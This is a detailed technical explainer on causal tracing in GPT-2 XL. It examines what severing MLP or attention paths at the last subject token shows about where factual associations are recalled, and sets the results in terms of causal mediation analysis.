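# Severing MLP or attention paths in causal tracing, and what it shows about factual recall

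## How causal tracing looks for the place where a fact is recalled

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model carry a factual prediction. The experimenter damages the part of a prompt that names the subject, so that the model loses the right answer, then restores one undamaged internal state at a time and measures how far the answer recovers. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), working mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They also ran a variant that severs one type of module while the restoration is in place. Severing the MLPs (the feed-forward parts of the layers) removed the recovery produced by restoring states in the lowest layers, while severing attention (the part that moves information between tokens) did not. They concluded that the MLPs are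 essential to recalling a fact. Whether that follows depends on what severing does to each type of module, which depends on how information gets from one token to another.

The method treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For the Space Needle, the subject is "The Space Needle", the relation is being in a city's downtown, and the object is "Seattle". The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" gives the subject and relation but leaves out the object. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and "recall" here means only that it assigns a high probability to "Seattle". Meng and colleagues restricted the experiment to facts that GPT-2 XL already completes correctly, since otherwise there would be no correct recall to disrupt.

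### Tokens, layers and what can reach what

GPT-2 XL's tokenizer splits the prompt into seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The first four make up the subject, so "le" is the last subject token, and "downtown" is the last prompt token. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that encodes the token and its position. The vector then passes through the layers, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state there. The hidden states form a grid of seven tokens by 48 layers.

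Each layer changes a hidden state only by adding to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's attention at the token, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP.

Attention and the MLP take different inputs. Attention at token $i$ computes a set of weights over the tokens up to and including $i$, and returns a weighted sum of their transformed hidden states from the layer below. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information from one token to another as the fundamental action of attention. The MLP takes only the token's own vector, with that layer's attention output already added in. It multiplies this vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.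 *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, specifies that the MLP runs on each position separately.

For the hidden state at "le" to represent the end of "Space Needle" rather than an isolated syllable, attention has to bring in information from the earlier tokens, because an MLP can't. An MLP at "le" can then process the combined information, and the next layer's attention can use what the MLP adds.

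GPT models also use causal masking. When computing attention weights, the model sets each token's scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero. Since information moves between tokens only through attention, later tokens never influence earlier ones at any layer.

A good deal follows from this for the Space Needle prompt:

- "le" is the first position at which the whole name is available. The hidden state at "Need" cannot depend on "le".
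- No hidden state at "le" can depend on the words "is in downtown". Whatever the model computes there about the Space Needle, it computes before the relation has appeared.
- An intervention at "le" changes nothing at "The", "Space" or "Need", in any layer. It can change only the higher layers at "le" itself and the higher layers at "is", "in" and "downtown".

For the same reason, the last position is the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model also computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state at that position. Anything at "le" that affects the answer must therefore reach "downtown", either directly or through "is" and "in", and only attention at those later tokens can carry it.

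### The three runs

Meng and colleagues based the experiment on causal mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect according to the intermediate variables it passes through. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) had already applied this method to language models in a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their example, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin, the mediator, which has its own effect on their health. In a language model, any internal state can be the mediator. The experimenter can run the same prompt through the model repeatedly, whereas a clinical researcher can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

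Causal tracing needs three runs. In the clean run the model processes the intact prompt, and the experimenter stores every hidden state. Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a notebook that reproduces the Space Needle example on GPT-2 XL, obtained a probability of 97.6% for "Seattle". (This is an unusually confident case; across the 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues sampled, the right answer averaged 27.0%.)

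In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens and then runs the model as usual. The embeddings of "is", "in" and "downtown" stay intact, but their hidden states soon differ from those in the clean run because attention at those tokens draws on the corrupted subject tokens. In Arora's corrupted run, the probability of "Seattle" falls to 2.6%. The other top-ranked tokens near it are "Los", "San", "Toronto", "Chicago" and "Houston", so the model still predicts a North American city but no longer singles out the correct one.

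*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying states between two runs picks out the components that deal with the difference between them. Here the difference is the identity of the subject. Causal tracing will therefore mostly miss any part of the model that determines that a city should come next, however necessary it may be, because that part does roughly the same thing in both runs.

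The results are sensitive to the amount of noise added. Meng and colleagues set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the model's token embeddings and repeated each prompt with ten different noise samples. They report that at one times the embeddings' standard deviation, the damage was too small for them to measure much. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noise corruption can fail at slightly lower levels, and they generally recommend replacing the subject with another real one.

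The third run is the corrupted run with one restoration. The model starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one token and one layer, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with its stored value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that normally. The experimenter repeats this run for every combination of token and layer, which makes 336 restorations for this prompt.

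Suppose causal tracing restores the clean hidden state at "le" after layer 10. The states at "le" in earlier layers remain corrupted. At layer 11, attention at "le" combines the clean state with the states of "The", "Space" and "Need", which stay corrupted at every layer because causal masking prevents those tokens from attending to "le". The MLP at layer 11 then receives the clean state plus this partly corrupted attention output, so the hidden states at "le" above layer 10 generally match neither the clean run nor the corrupted run. From layer 11 on, attention at "is", "in" and "downtown" can also use the restored information.

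### Total effect and indirect effect

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ for its probability in the corrupted run when the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$ has its clean value. The total effect is what the noise cost:

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

The indirect effect of a state is what restoring that state won back:

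$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

For Arora's two runs, the total effect is 97.6 − 2.6 = 95.0 percentage points. If restoring some state brought "Seattle" back to 60% (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 60 − 2.6 = 57.4 points. Averaging over many facts gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect for each position in the grid.

An indirect effect is hard to interpret without the total effect. A recovery of eight points would be slight for the Space Needle fact but substantial for a fact with a total effect of only 20 points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the procedure to models that fill in masked tokens, therefore also expresses the recovery as a percentage of the total effect, where 0 means that the restoration recovered nothing and 100 means that it fully recovered the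 clean prediction. The invented case above would score about 60.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the answer. Testing whether it is necessary requires copying corrupted states into a clean run. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two components together, restoring either one alone leaves the other corrupted and does not restore the answer, so both show an indirect effect of zero even though the model needs both.

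### The early site and the late site

When Meng and colleagues averaged the indirect effects over their 1,000 facts, the large values were in two regions of the grid. One, called the late site, is in the last layers at the last prompt token ("downtown" in the running example). The other, called the early site, is in the middle layers at the last subject token ("le") and peaks around layer 15 in GPT-2 XL.

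Meng and colleagues note that the late site is unsurprising. The model computes its prediction from the final-layer hidden state at "downtown", so restoring that state must restore the clean prediction, and its indirect effect equals the total effect. The model doesn't use the final-layer hidden states at other tokens, such as "le", so restoring any of them must have an indirect effect of exactly zero.

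The early site is not guaranteed in this way. The noise destroyed information spread over four tokens, and three of them are still corrupted when the experimenter restores a state at "le". The new finding was that restoring this one vector in the middle of the network still recovers so much of the answer. This holds on average, but in some individual traces the decisive state is elsewhere. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, it was at "Windows", the first word of the name.

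### What restoring a hidden state leaves open

It is tempting to go straight from the two sites to an account of how the model works. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents the Space Needle example as revealing that the model processes factual information in early MLP layers at the subject and later transfers it to the final token through attention. That may be right, but the effects of restoring hidden states cannot establish it by themselves. Applying the layer update repeatedly shows why:

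$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

A hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and every attention and MLP output at that token so far. Copying the state at "le" after layer 15 therefore copies 15 attention outputs and 15 MLP outputs together, and the indirect effect measured is that of the whole sum.

Causal tracing can restore the outputs of one module type alone. *PRISM Edit* (2026), a paper on editing facts that change over time, describes setting the MLP output to its clean value while keeping the attention output corrupted, or the reverse. Meng and colleagues did this too. Restoring a single module's output had a negligible effect, which they took to mean that the decisive information accumulates over layers, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time.

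This only partly answers the question, because an MLP's output in the clean run depends on inputs that attention helped produce. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example of a closely similar problem. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and then one MLP neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back the answer, but restoring the head's output alone does not, because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted. Someone who looked only at these results would attribute the answer entirely to the neuron, even though the neuron depends on the head to supply "Nobel".

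The same uncertainty applies to the layers above the restored state. Suppose restoring "le" after layer 5 brings "Seattle" back. That vector already contains the attention and MLP outputs of five layers, but 43 more layers of attention and MLPs follow at the same token, and any of them might turn a representation of the name into something from which the model can get the city. Later attention at "downtown" must still fetch the result. The indirect effect is a single number for that whole route, and it would be the same whether the MLPs or attention at "le" made that conversion.

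## The severing experiment on GPT-2 XL, step by step

Before severing any paths, Meng and colleagues had measured how much restoring different internal states helped recover the right answer. At the last subject token, restoring MLP states had helped much more than restoring attention states. The severing experiment was a second test of that result, on the same model and 1,000 facts.

### The results that prompted it

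The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built for their work on model editing. For each fact, they gave GPT-2 XL the start of a sentence and let it continue greedily, always taking the most probable next token. They kept the text if it named the correct object before any other capitalised word, and cut it off just before the object to get the prompt. The correct object was therefore the model's top prediction on every prompt, even though its probability in the clean run averages only 27.0%.

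Adding noise to the subject lowers that average to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of this drop was recovered at the last subject token. The last column is the recovered amount divided by 18.6.

| Restored at the last subject token | Average indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, layer 15 | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | 6.6 points | 35% |
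| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | 1.6 points | 9% |

Each row gives the result at the best layer, or the best group of layers. (The numbering starts from 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth.)

An appendix to the paper says that restoring the layer-15 state raises the answer's probability to 15.0%, but adding the reported gain of 8.7 points to the 8.47% baseline gives about 17.2%. The same appendix gives 15.0% for restoring the ten MLP outputs, which roughly matches their reported gain of 6.6 points, so someone may have copied the number from one passage to the other. With either figure, restoring the hidden state recovers about as much probability as restoring the MLP outputs, or more, and both recover far more than restoring attention.

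These are averages at a fixed layer, and the best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, the probability after restoration averaged 19.5%. Picking the best group of ten MLP outputs for each fact gave 23.6%, not far below the clean run's 27.0%. The same procedure for attention gave 19.4%, but that includes groups at the end of the prompt, where attention has its largest effect. All three figures are probably slightly too high, since the largest of many measurements tends to be large partly by luck.

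### What the ten-layer windows can and cannot show

Each window covers ten layers, from four below its centre to five above, except near the bottom and top of the network, where it is cut short. The strongest MLP window at the last subject token is centred at layer 17, so it covers layers 13 to 22. Arora also plots each module result at the centre of a ten-layer interval.

A ten-layer window can't isolate a single layer. The windows centred on layers 16 and 17 share nine layers, so a peak at 17 is no reason to think that layer 17 stores the fact.

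The 6.6 points also can't be treated as part of the 8.7. The hidden state after layer 15 contains the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 15, while the best MLP window replaces those of layers 13 to 22. Only three layers are in both ranges, and the other seven in the window come after layer 15.

The last subject token might look special only because it is the last token to receive noise. Meng and colleagues tested this by also corrupting the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat, which they attributed to the model losing some of its ability to process the relation. But the effects were still concentrated at the last subject token, and the MLP effects there were still pronounced. They also tried noise matched to the mean and covariance of real token embeddings, and noise from a uniform distribution. Both gave smaller effects than the original noise, but the effects were still large enough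 to trace. I take this as decent evidence that the early site is not an artefact of one choice of noise.

But the clean MLP outputs depend on attention supplying an intact name, so the window results don't show whether the model needs the MLPs to get from an early hidden state at "le" to "Seattle". To test that, Meng and colleagues went back to restoring one hidden state and limited how the model could process it afterwards.

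### The procedure

For a token $i$ and a layer $l$, the MLP version runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. Store the output of every MLP at token $i$, along with the probability of the right answer.
2. Start again from the same noisy embeddings. At token $i$, overwrite the hidden state after layer $l$ with its clean value.
3. In every layer above $l$, replace the MLP's output at token $i$ with the stored one.
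4. Let the model compute everything else as usual. Take the probability of the right answer and subtract the corrupted probability from step 1.
5. Repeat for every layer, for ten noise samples and for all 1,000 facts, then average the results at each layer.

The attention version stores and replaces the attention outputs at token $i$ instead. Leaving out step 3 gives the unsevered curve. Each point on a curve averages 10,000 restorations.

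In symbols, let a star mark a stored value from the corrupted run, and a tilde a value that the model computes during the severed run. Both versions start from the clean state, $\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)}$. For each layer $k$ above $l$, severing the MLPs gives

$$\tilde h_i^{(k)} = \tilde h_i^{(k-1)} + \tilde a_i^{(k)} + m_{i*}^{(k)}$$

and severing attention gives

$$\tilde h_i^{(k)} = \tilde h_i^{(k-1)} + a_{i*}^{(k)} + \tilde m_i^{(k)}$$

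The severed MLPs at "le" still add a vector to the hidden state in every layer, but each vector is fixed at what the MLP produced for a garbled name, whatever state the experimenter restores. Severing therefore differs from a knockout, which usually sets a module's output to zero.

The stored outputs need to come from a run with the same noise sample. Otherwise, step 3 would change the hidden states at "le" even without any restoration, and the result would mix that change with the effect of the restoration.

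Freezing the MLPs at layer $l$ and below as well makes no difference, because the model repeats the corrupted run exactly up to that point, so those MLPs produce their stored outputs anyway. Meng and colleagues released their code in a repository called *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, which includes a notebook for running causal traces on any statement.

### What keeps running

Severing affects one type of module at one token. When the MLPs at "le" are frozen, attention at "le" still responds to the restored state, although the other three subject tokens it draws on remain corrupted. Every module runs normally at "is", "in" and "downtown". Attention at those tokens can draw on "le" in each layer above the restored one, and the MLPs at those tokens can process the information that attention brings in.

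Severing attention here means freezing attention at "le", which fixes what "le" receives through attention. The token "downtown" can still attend to "le", because that happens in the attention modules at "downtown". If the experiment blocked every later token from attending to "le", the restored state could never reach the answer, and the indirect effect would be zero at every layer.

The modules at later tokens could also compensate for the frozen MLPs. Suppose that after layer 5 the state at "le" identifies the Space Needle but contains nothing about Seattle. The procedure still allows attention to copy this state to "downtown", where the MLPs could then produce the city. So if freezing the MLPs at "le" removes the recovery, the route through later tokens was not enough to replace them, at least when the rest of the subject is corrupted.

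Now suppose the experimenter restores the state at "le" after layer 25, when it already contains the city. The frozen MLPs in later layers can't respond to the restored state, but they don't erase it, since each layer only adds to what is there. Attention at "downtown" can still pick up the city, so most of the recovery should remain.

Meng and colleagues describe the method as a way to probe path-specific effects, a term from causal inference for the part of an effect that travels along particular paths. Severing the MLPs at "le" leaves only the paths that avoid them.

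### What happened to the curves

When Meng and colleagues severed the MLPs at the last subject token, restoring a clean state in the lowest layers no longer did much to recover the answer, but restoring one in higher layers kept most of its causal effect. When they severed attention instead, they saw no such transition between lower and higher layers, and no similar gap between the severed and unsevered curves.

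For the Space Needle prompt, this pattern would mean that restoring a clean early-layer state at "le" helps only if the MLPs above it can respond to it, while restoring one from a higher layer helps even if they can't. Between those layers, the MLPs at "le" would have added something that the later tokens depend on. Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs store the facts.

The paper plots the severed curves but doesn't report the values behind them, so readers can only estimate the size of the drop from the graph. The same is true for attention. The phrase "no similar gap" would be compatible with a small loss.

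The curves must meet at the top of the network whatever the MLPs do, because no layers remain to freeze after the last one. Meng and colleagues indicate roughly how far down the curves separate when they explain why they chose layer 18 for their edits to the model. They say that MLP outputs begin to switch from acting as keys to acting as values at about this layer. In their terms, a key is a vector that identifies the subject, and a value is one that encodes what the model has learned about it. If so, the outputs below layer 18 mostly help later MLPs look up the subject, and those above it mostly carry the result.

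That interpretation is based on an average, so the switch may not be gradual or occur at layer 18 for any particular fact. If the MLPs finished processing one fact at layer 12 and another at layer 24, averaging the two would produce a smooth transition that neither fact has.

### Individual facts

Meng and colleagues also plotted ten individual traces, with and without the MLPs frozen. Five follow the average pattern. In these five, restoring the last subject token has a strong effect over a range of layers, and freezing the MLPs removes the effect in the early layers but leaves it in the later ones. So the average pattern occurs within single facts and is not just a result of averaging facts that behave differently.

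The other five traces cover three facts that don't fit the pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, whose headquarters are in Tokyo, the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" seems not to matter. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word is "Madame". In both cases, restoring the last subject token has no strong effect, and in one it makes the right answer less likely. For the third fact, the last subject token has only a weak effect, and no other token in the name stands out.

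We learn very little about how the model recalls the location of Mitsubishi Electric by severing the MLPs at "Electric", because restoring the state there produced no substantial recovery for severing to reduce. The fact still counts towards an average taken at the last subject token, so it lowers the average unsevered effect while adding almost no information about whether the MLPs are needed. Severing the MLPs at "Mitsubishi" instead would test a different set of modules, because the MLPs at "Electric" would keep running.

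In the Windows Media Player trace, the information from "Windows" seems to take an even less direct route, passing through attention at "Media". Freezing the MLPs at "Player", the final word of the name, would not affect the decisive lookup at "Windows".

In the Madame de Montesson case, the model may not be recalling a fact about her at all. "Madame" is a French title, which makes a French place of death likely whoever the person is. Meng and colleagues describe another low-confidence case, in which the model seems to guess that someone plays the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt, with no decisive MLP outputs anywhere in the name. Both completions are correct, so a sample selected for correct completions can include them. The ten severed traces were hand-picked, so the even split between those that fit and those that don't doesn't show how common each kind is among the 1,000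 facts.

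## What the gap between the severed and unsevered curves measures

The case for the MLPs depends on the size of the gap between the severed and unsevered curves in the lowest layers. The gaps for MLPs and attention need not add up to the whole recovery, so the MLP gap should not be read as the MLPs' share of the recall, with the rest credited to attention.

### Four runs and the differences between them

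For a given prompt, token and layer $l$, let $Y(h, m)$ be the probability of the right answer when the token's hidden state after layer $l$ is $h$ and the MLPs above that layer output $m$ at that token. The state $h$ is either clean ($c$) or corrupted ($*$). Let $m(c)$ be the outputs of those MLPs when the clean state is restored, and $m(*)$ their outputs in the corrupted run. Everything else runs normally on the corrupted prompt.

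This gives four possible runs, shown here with invented probabilities:

| State after layer $l$ | Later MLP outputs | Run | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $*$ | $m(*)$ | Corrupted run | 8% |
| $c$ | $m(c)$ | Ordinary restoration | 17% |
| $c$ | $m(*)$ | Restoration with the MLPs severed | 10% |
| $*$ | $m(c)$ | Corrupted run with only the MLP outputs replaced | 12% |

The severing experiment uses the first three:

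$$\text{unsevered effect} = Y(c, m(c)) - Y(*, m(*)) = 17 - 8 = 9$$

$$\text{severed effect} = Y(c, m(*)) - Y(*, m(*)) = 10 - 8 = 2$$

$$\text{gap} = Y(c, m(c)) - Y(c, m(*)) = 17 - 10 = 7$$

The corrupted baseline cancels out of the gap. The two remaining runs both restore the clean state and differ only in whether the MLPs above it can respond. The gap is therefore the recovery lost when those MLPs can't respond.

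The fourth run gives another way to measure the MLPs' contribution, which I'll call the MLP-only effect:

$$\text{MLP-only effect} = Y(*, m(c)) - Y(*, m(*)) = 12 - 8 = 4$$

Here the state stays corrupted, but the MLPs' outputs are what they would have been with a clean state. So the same MLPs contribute seven points by one measure and four by the other.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

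These differences have names in causal mediation analysis. Causal tracing treats the noise as the cause and the hidden state as the mediator, so the recovery from restoring a state is an indirect effect. In the severing experiment, however, the restored state is the cause and the later MLP outputs are the mediator, so the same recovery is the total effect.

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl defines the natural direct effect as the result of changing the cause while the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change. This is the severed effect. The natural indirect effect is the result of leaving the cause unchanged and giving the mediator the value it would have had after the change, which is the MLP-only effect.

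The two do not generally add up to the total. Pearl proves a different relationship, in which $x$ is the new value of the cause and $x^*$ is the old one:

$$\text{TE}(x, x^*) = \text{NDE}(x, x^*) - \text{NIE}(x^*, x)$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from $x$ back to $x^*$. In the severing experiment, this means starting from the clean state with responsive MLPs, then switching the MLPs back to their corrupted outputs. The gap is the size of the resulting loss. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they need not in a transformer, which isn't linear.

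The drug and aspirin example that Vig and colleagues used comes from Pearl, who also describes an extreme case in which the patient takes aspirin only when treated and the drug works only when aspirin is present. If we give the drug but hold aspirin at its untreated level of zero, nothing happens, so the drug has no natural direct effect, even though it works when the patient also takes aspirin. Similarly, a severed effect of zero shows that the clean state cannot help without the MLPs' response, but not how much the state itself contributes when they do respond.

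Pearl contrasts natural effects with controlled ones, where the experimenter fixes the mediator at a chosen level. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin measures a controlled effect. Knocking out the MLPs is similar, while severing measures a natural effect.

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) shows that in medicine even a randomised crossover trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. With a language model, the experimenter can measure all four probabilities. But if the clean state and the MLP outputs interact in their effect on the answer, there is still no unique way to divide the recovery into direct and indirect effects.

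Pearl defines a path-specific effect by selecting some of the arrows in a causal graph. Each variable receives its new inputs along the selected arrows and its old inputs along all the others. For the severing experiment, we select every arrow except those leading into the MLPs at "le" above layer $l$. These MLPs therefore produce the same outputs as in the corrupted run, and the severed effect is the path-specific effect along all the paths that avoid them.

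The gap is the total effect minus the path-specific effect that remains when the MLPs are severed. It covers every route through at least one severed MLP, including routes that also use attention at "le". It also includes any extra effect that arises when information travels along both these routes and routes that avoid the severed MLPs.

### Whether the MLPs are needed, and whether they suffice

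The gap tests whether the MLPs' response is needed, given a clean state. The MLP-only effect tests whether that response is sufficient without one. The difference between these measures is the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(c, m(c)) - Y(c, m(*)) - Y(*, m(c)) + Y(*, m(*))$$

With the invented probabilities, the interaction is 17 − 10 − 12 + 8 = 3 points. The unsevered effect of nine points is the sum of a severed effect of two, an MLP-only effect of four and an interaction of three. VanderWeele (2013) proposed this kind of division in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* and pointed out that what researchers often call the indirect effect already contains an interaction.

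A positive interaction could arise if attention at "downtown" used one part of the vector at "le" to find the right token and another part to read the city. If the clean state supplies the first part and the MLPs supply the second, restoring the MLP outputs alone achieves little, because the later tokens don't attend to "le" strongly enough to pick up the city. The MLPs are then not sufficient for the recovery, but they are necessary, since freezing them removes all of it.

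The interaction can also be negative. If the clean state already contains "Seattle" and the MLPs add it again, either source may be enough to produce the answer. Restoring the MLP outputs alone would then bring back the answer, but freezing them would barely lower its probability.

Both patterns occur in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module, in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

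For one head that helps produce the right name, restoring its output alone in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same output in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281. For nine heads that track repeated names, restoring any one alone had almost no effect, but corrupting them one at a time in the clean run placed all nine among the 26 most important of the model's 144 heads.

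For a single component, Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a formula for the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change that the corruption makes to the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change to everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of the second derivatives of the model's output measure. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the output measure changes linearly with the hidden state, and it can be larger when the changes are larger.

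They also ranked attention heads by both measures on several tasks. When the corruption only switched a word between singular and plural, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task of predicting a later year, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was only 0.10. The noise in causal tracing heavily alters every subject token, so it is risky to assume that interactions are small in the severing experiment.

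Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs alone and recovered 6.6 points, but this isn't quite the MLP-only effect defined above. They restored ten layers at a time, not every MLP above a chosen state. They also took the outputs from the clean run, in which attention had access to the whole undamaged name, whereas the outputs $m(c)$ come from a run in which "The", "Space" and "Need" are still corrupted. To measure the MLP-only effect directly, an experimenter would save the MLP outputs during the ordinary restoration and insert them into a corrupted run with the same noise.

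"Natural indirect effect" has two meanings in this literature. Pearl uses it for the MLP-only effect, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. They follow VanderWeele in reserving "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that corresponds to the gap between the two curves. The word "pure" goes back to Robins and Greenland, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl adopted their definition of a pure direct effect but renamed it "natural".

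### An invented example with three MLP layers

Suppose restoring an early state at "le" recovers nine points, three from each of three later MLPs. Assume also that these contributions add, that attention at "le" plays no part, and that the unsevered effect is nine points wherever we restore the state.

| Where we restore the clean state | Unsevered effect | Severed effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
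| Before MLP 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| After MLP 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| After MLP 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| After MLP 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A clean state restored after MLP 1 already contains that MLP's contribution, so freezing MLPs 2 and 3 can remove only the six points they would have added. When the state is restored after MLP 3, no MLPs remain to freeze, so the severed and unsevered runs are identical.

The layers where the gap closes can be informative about recall, but the fact that it closes is not, because it has to close by the top of any network. In this example, the height of the gap is the combined contribution of all the MLPs above the restored state, and its drop from one row to the next is the contribution of a single MLP.

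Now suppose MLP 2 contributes all nine points. The gaps become 9, 9, 0 and 0. The gap before MLP 1 is nine points, even though MLP 1 contributes nothing. Only the drop between the second and third rows shows that the contribution comes from MLP 2.

The slope can still mislead if one MLP depends on another. Suppose MLP 1 converts the name into a form that MLP 2 can look up, and MLP 2 then produces the city. Restoring the state after MLP 1 and freezing MLP 2 still recovers nothing, so the gaps are again 9, 9, 0 and 0. The slope would therefore place the whole effect at MLP 2, even though both MLPs are necessary. The slope locates the point at which later tokens can use the state without further processing by the MLPs at "le", but earlier MLPs may have been essential to producing that state.

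The gap doesn't have to shrink steadily either. If the three MLPs contribute 6, 6 and −3 points, the severed effects are 0, 6, 12 and 9, and the gaps are 9, 3, −3 and 0. The gap is negative after MLP 2 because freezing the remaining MLP improves the answer. A negative contribution is plausible, since Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers have found attention heads that consistently reduce performance on the task under study.

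The unsevered curve for GPT-2 XL falls from its middle-layer peak to zero at the top layer, and the gap can shrink during that fall because there is less recovery for severing to remove. A rise in the severed curve while the unsevered curve holds steady is better evidence that earlier layers have added something useful.

Even that rise may not come entirely from the MLPs. Restoring the state one layer higher also adds that layer's clean attention output, which the severed run restored one layer lower had to compute from partly corrupted tokens. The same change affects the unsevered curve, so subtracting the curves removes attention's contribution if the effects of attention and the MLPs add, but not if they interact.

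### Why the MLP and attention gaps need not add up

A further, hypothetical run with both module types frozen helps in interpreting the MLP and attention gaps together. The table gives invented effects, in percentage points, of restoring one state under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Nothing frozen | MLPs frozen | Attention frozen | Both frozen | MLP gap | Attention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
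| Separate contributions | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Both needed in sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Either one suffices | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither one needed | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The MLP and attention gaps add up to the total recovery only when the two contribute separately. If attention has to move information that an MLP then converts into the answer, freezing either one removes all nine points of recovery, and the gaps sum to 18. A large MLP gap therefore doesn't imply that attention contributes little.

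If either module type can produce the answer without the other, both gaps are zero, even though freezing both would remove the whole recovery. Both gaps are also zero if the restored state already contains everything later tokens need. Only the run with both module types frozen distinguishes these cases.

The two gaps overlap because many routes use both attention and MLPs. Within one layer at "le", information can skip both modules, pass through attention, pass through the MLP, or pass through attention and then the MLP. That makes four routes per layer and 64 across three layers. Severing the MLPs leaves eight of them open, and so does severing attention, with the route that skips every module open in both cases. The other 49 routes use both module types, so severing either type closes them. The number of routes doesn't measure how much each contributes, but anything travelling along those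 49 can count towards both gaps.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the effects of corrupting two groups of attention heads were not additive on the task with John and Mary. Corrupting the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as performing the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These losses sum to 6.19, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by only 3.68, less than corrupting the 26 alone. The other 118 heads helped while the 26 were intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name when the 26 were corrupted.

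Backup mechanisms are often only partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, in which backups replaced about 70% of a lost contribution. The measured effect of freezing a component with such a backup would be only about 30% of what the component normally adds. So a small attention gap might mean that attention contributes little, that MLPs can largely replace it, or that attention had made its contribution before the restored layer.

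### Common mistakes in reading the curves

An average gap can hide facts with opposite patterns. If severing attention lowers one fact's score by six points and raises another's by six, the average gap is zero, even though attention matters for both. A narrow confidence interval doesn't rule this out, because it describes uncertainty about the average rather than the spread between facts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues had narrow intervals from 1,000 pairs of prompts, yet for 22 of the 26 main heads, the effect of restoring the head alone had a standard deviation across prompts larger than the absolute value of its mean. Plotting the gap for each fact would show whether the average describes most of them.

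Percentages can mislead when the unsevered effect is small. Suppose severing reduces one fact's effect from 10 points to 8, and another's from 0.5 to zero. The drops are 20% and 100%, which average 60%. Yet across both facts, severing removed only 2.5 of the 10.5 points, or 24%. The percentage can also fall below 0% or exceed 100%. In the example with a harmful third MLP, restoring the state after MLP 2 gives a gap of −3 and an unsevered effect of 9, so the MLPs' calculated share is −33%. Shellenberger (2024), in slides on mediation analysis, warns that such proportions aren't evidence for or against mediation on their own.

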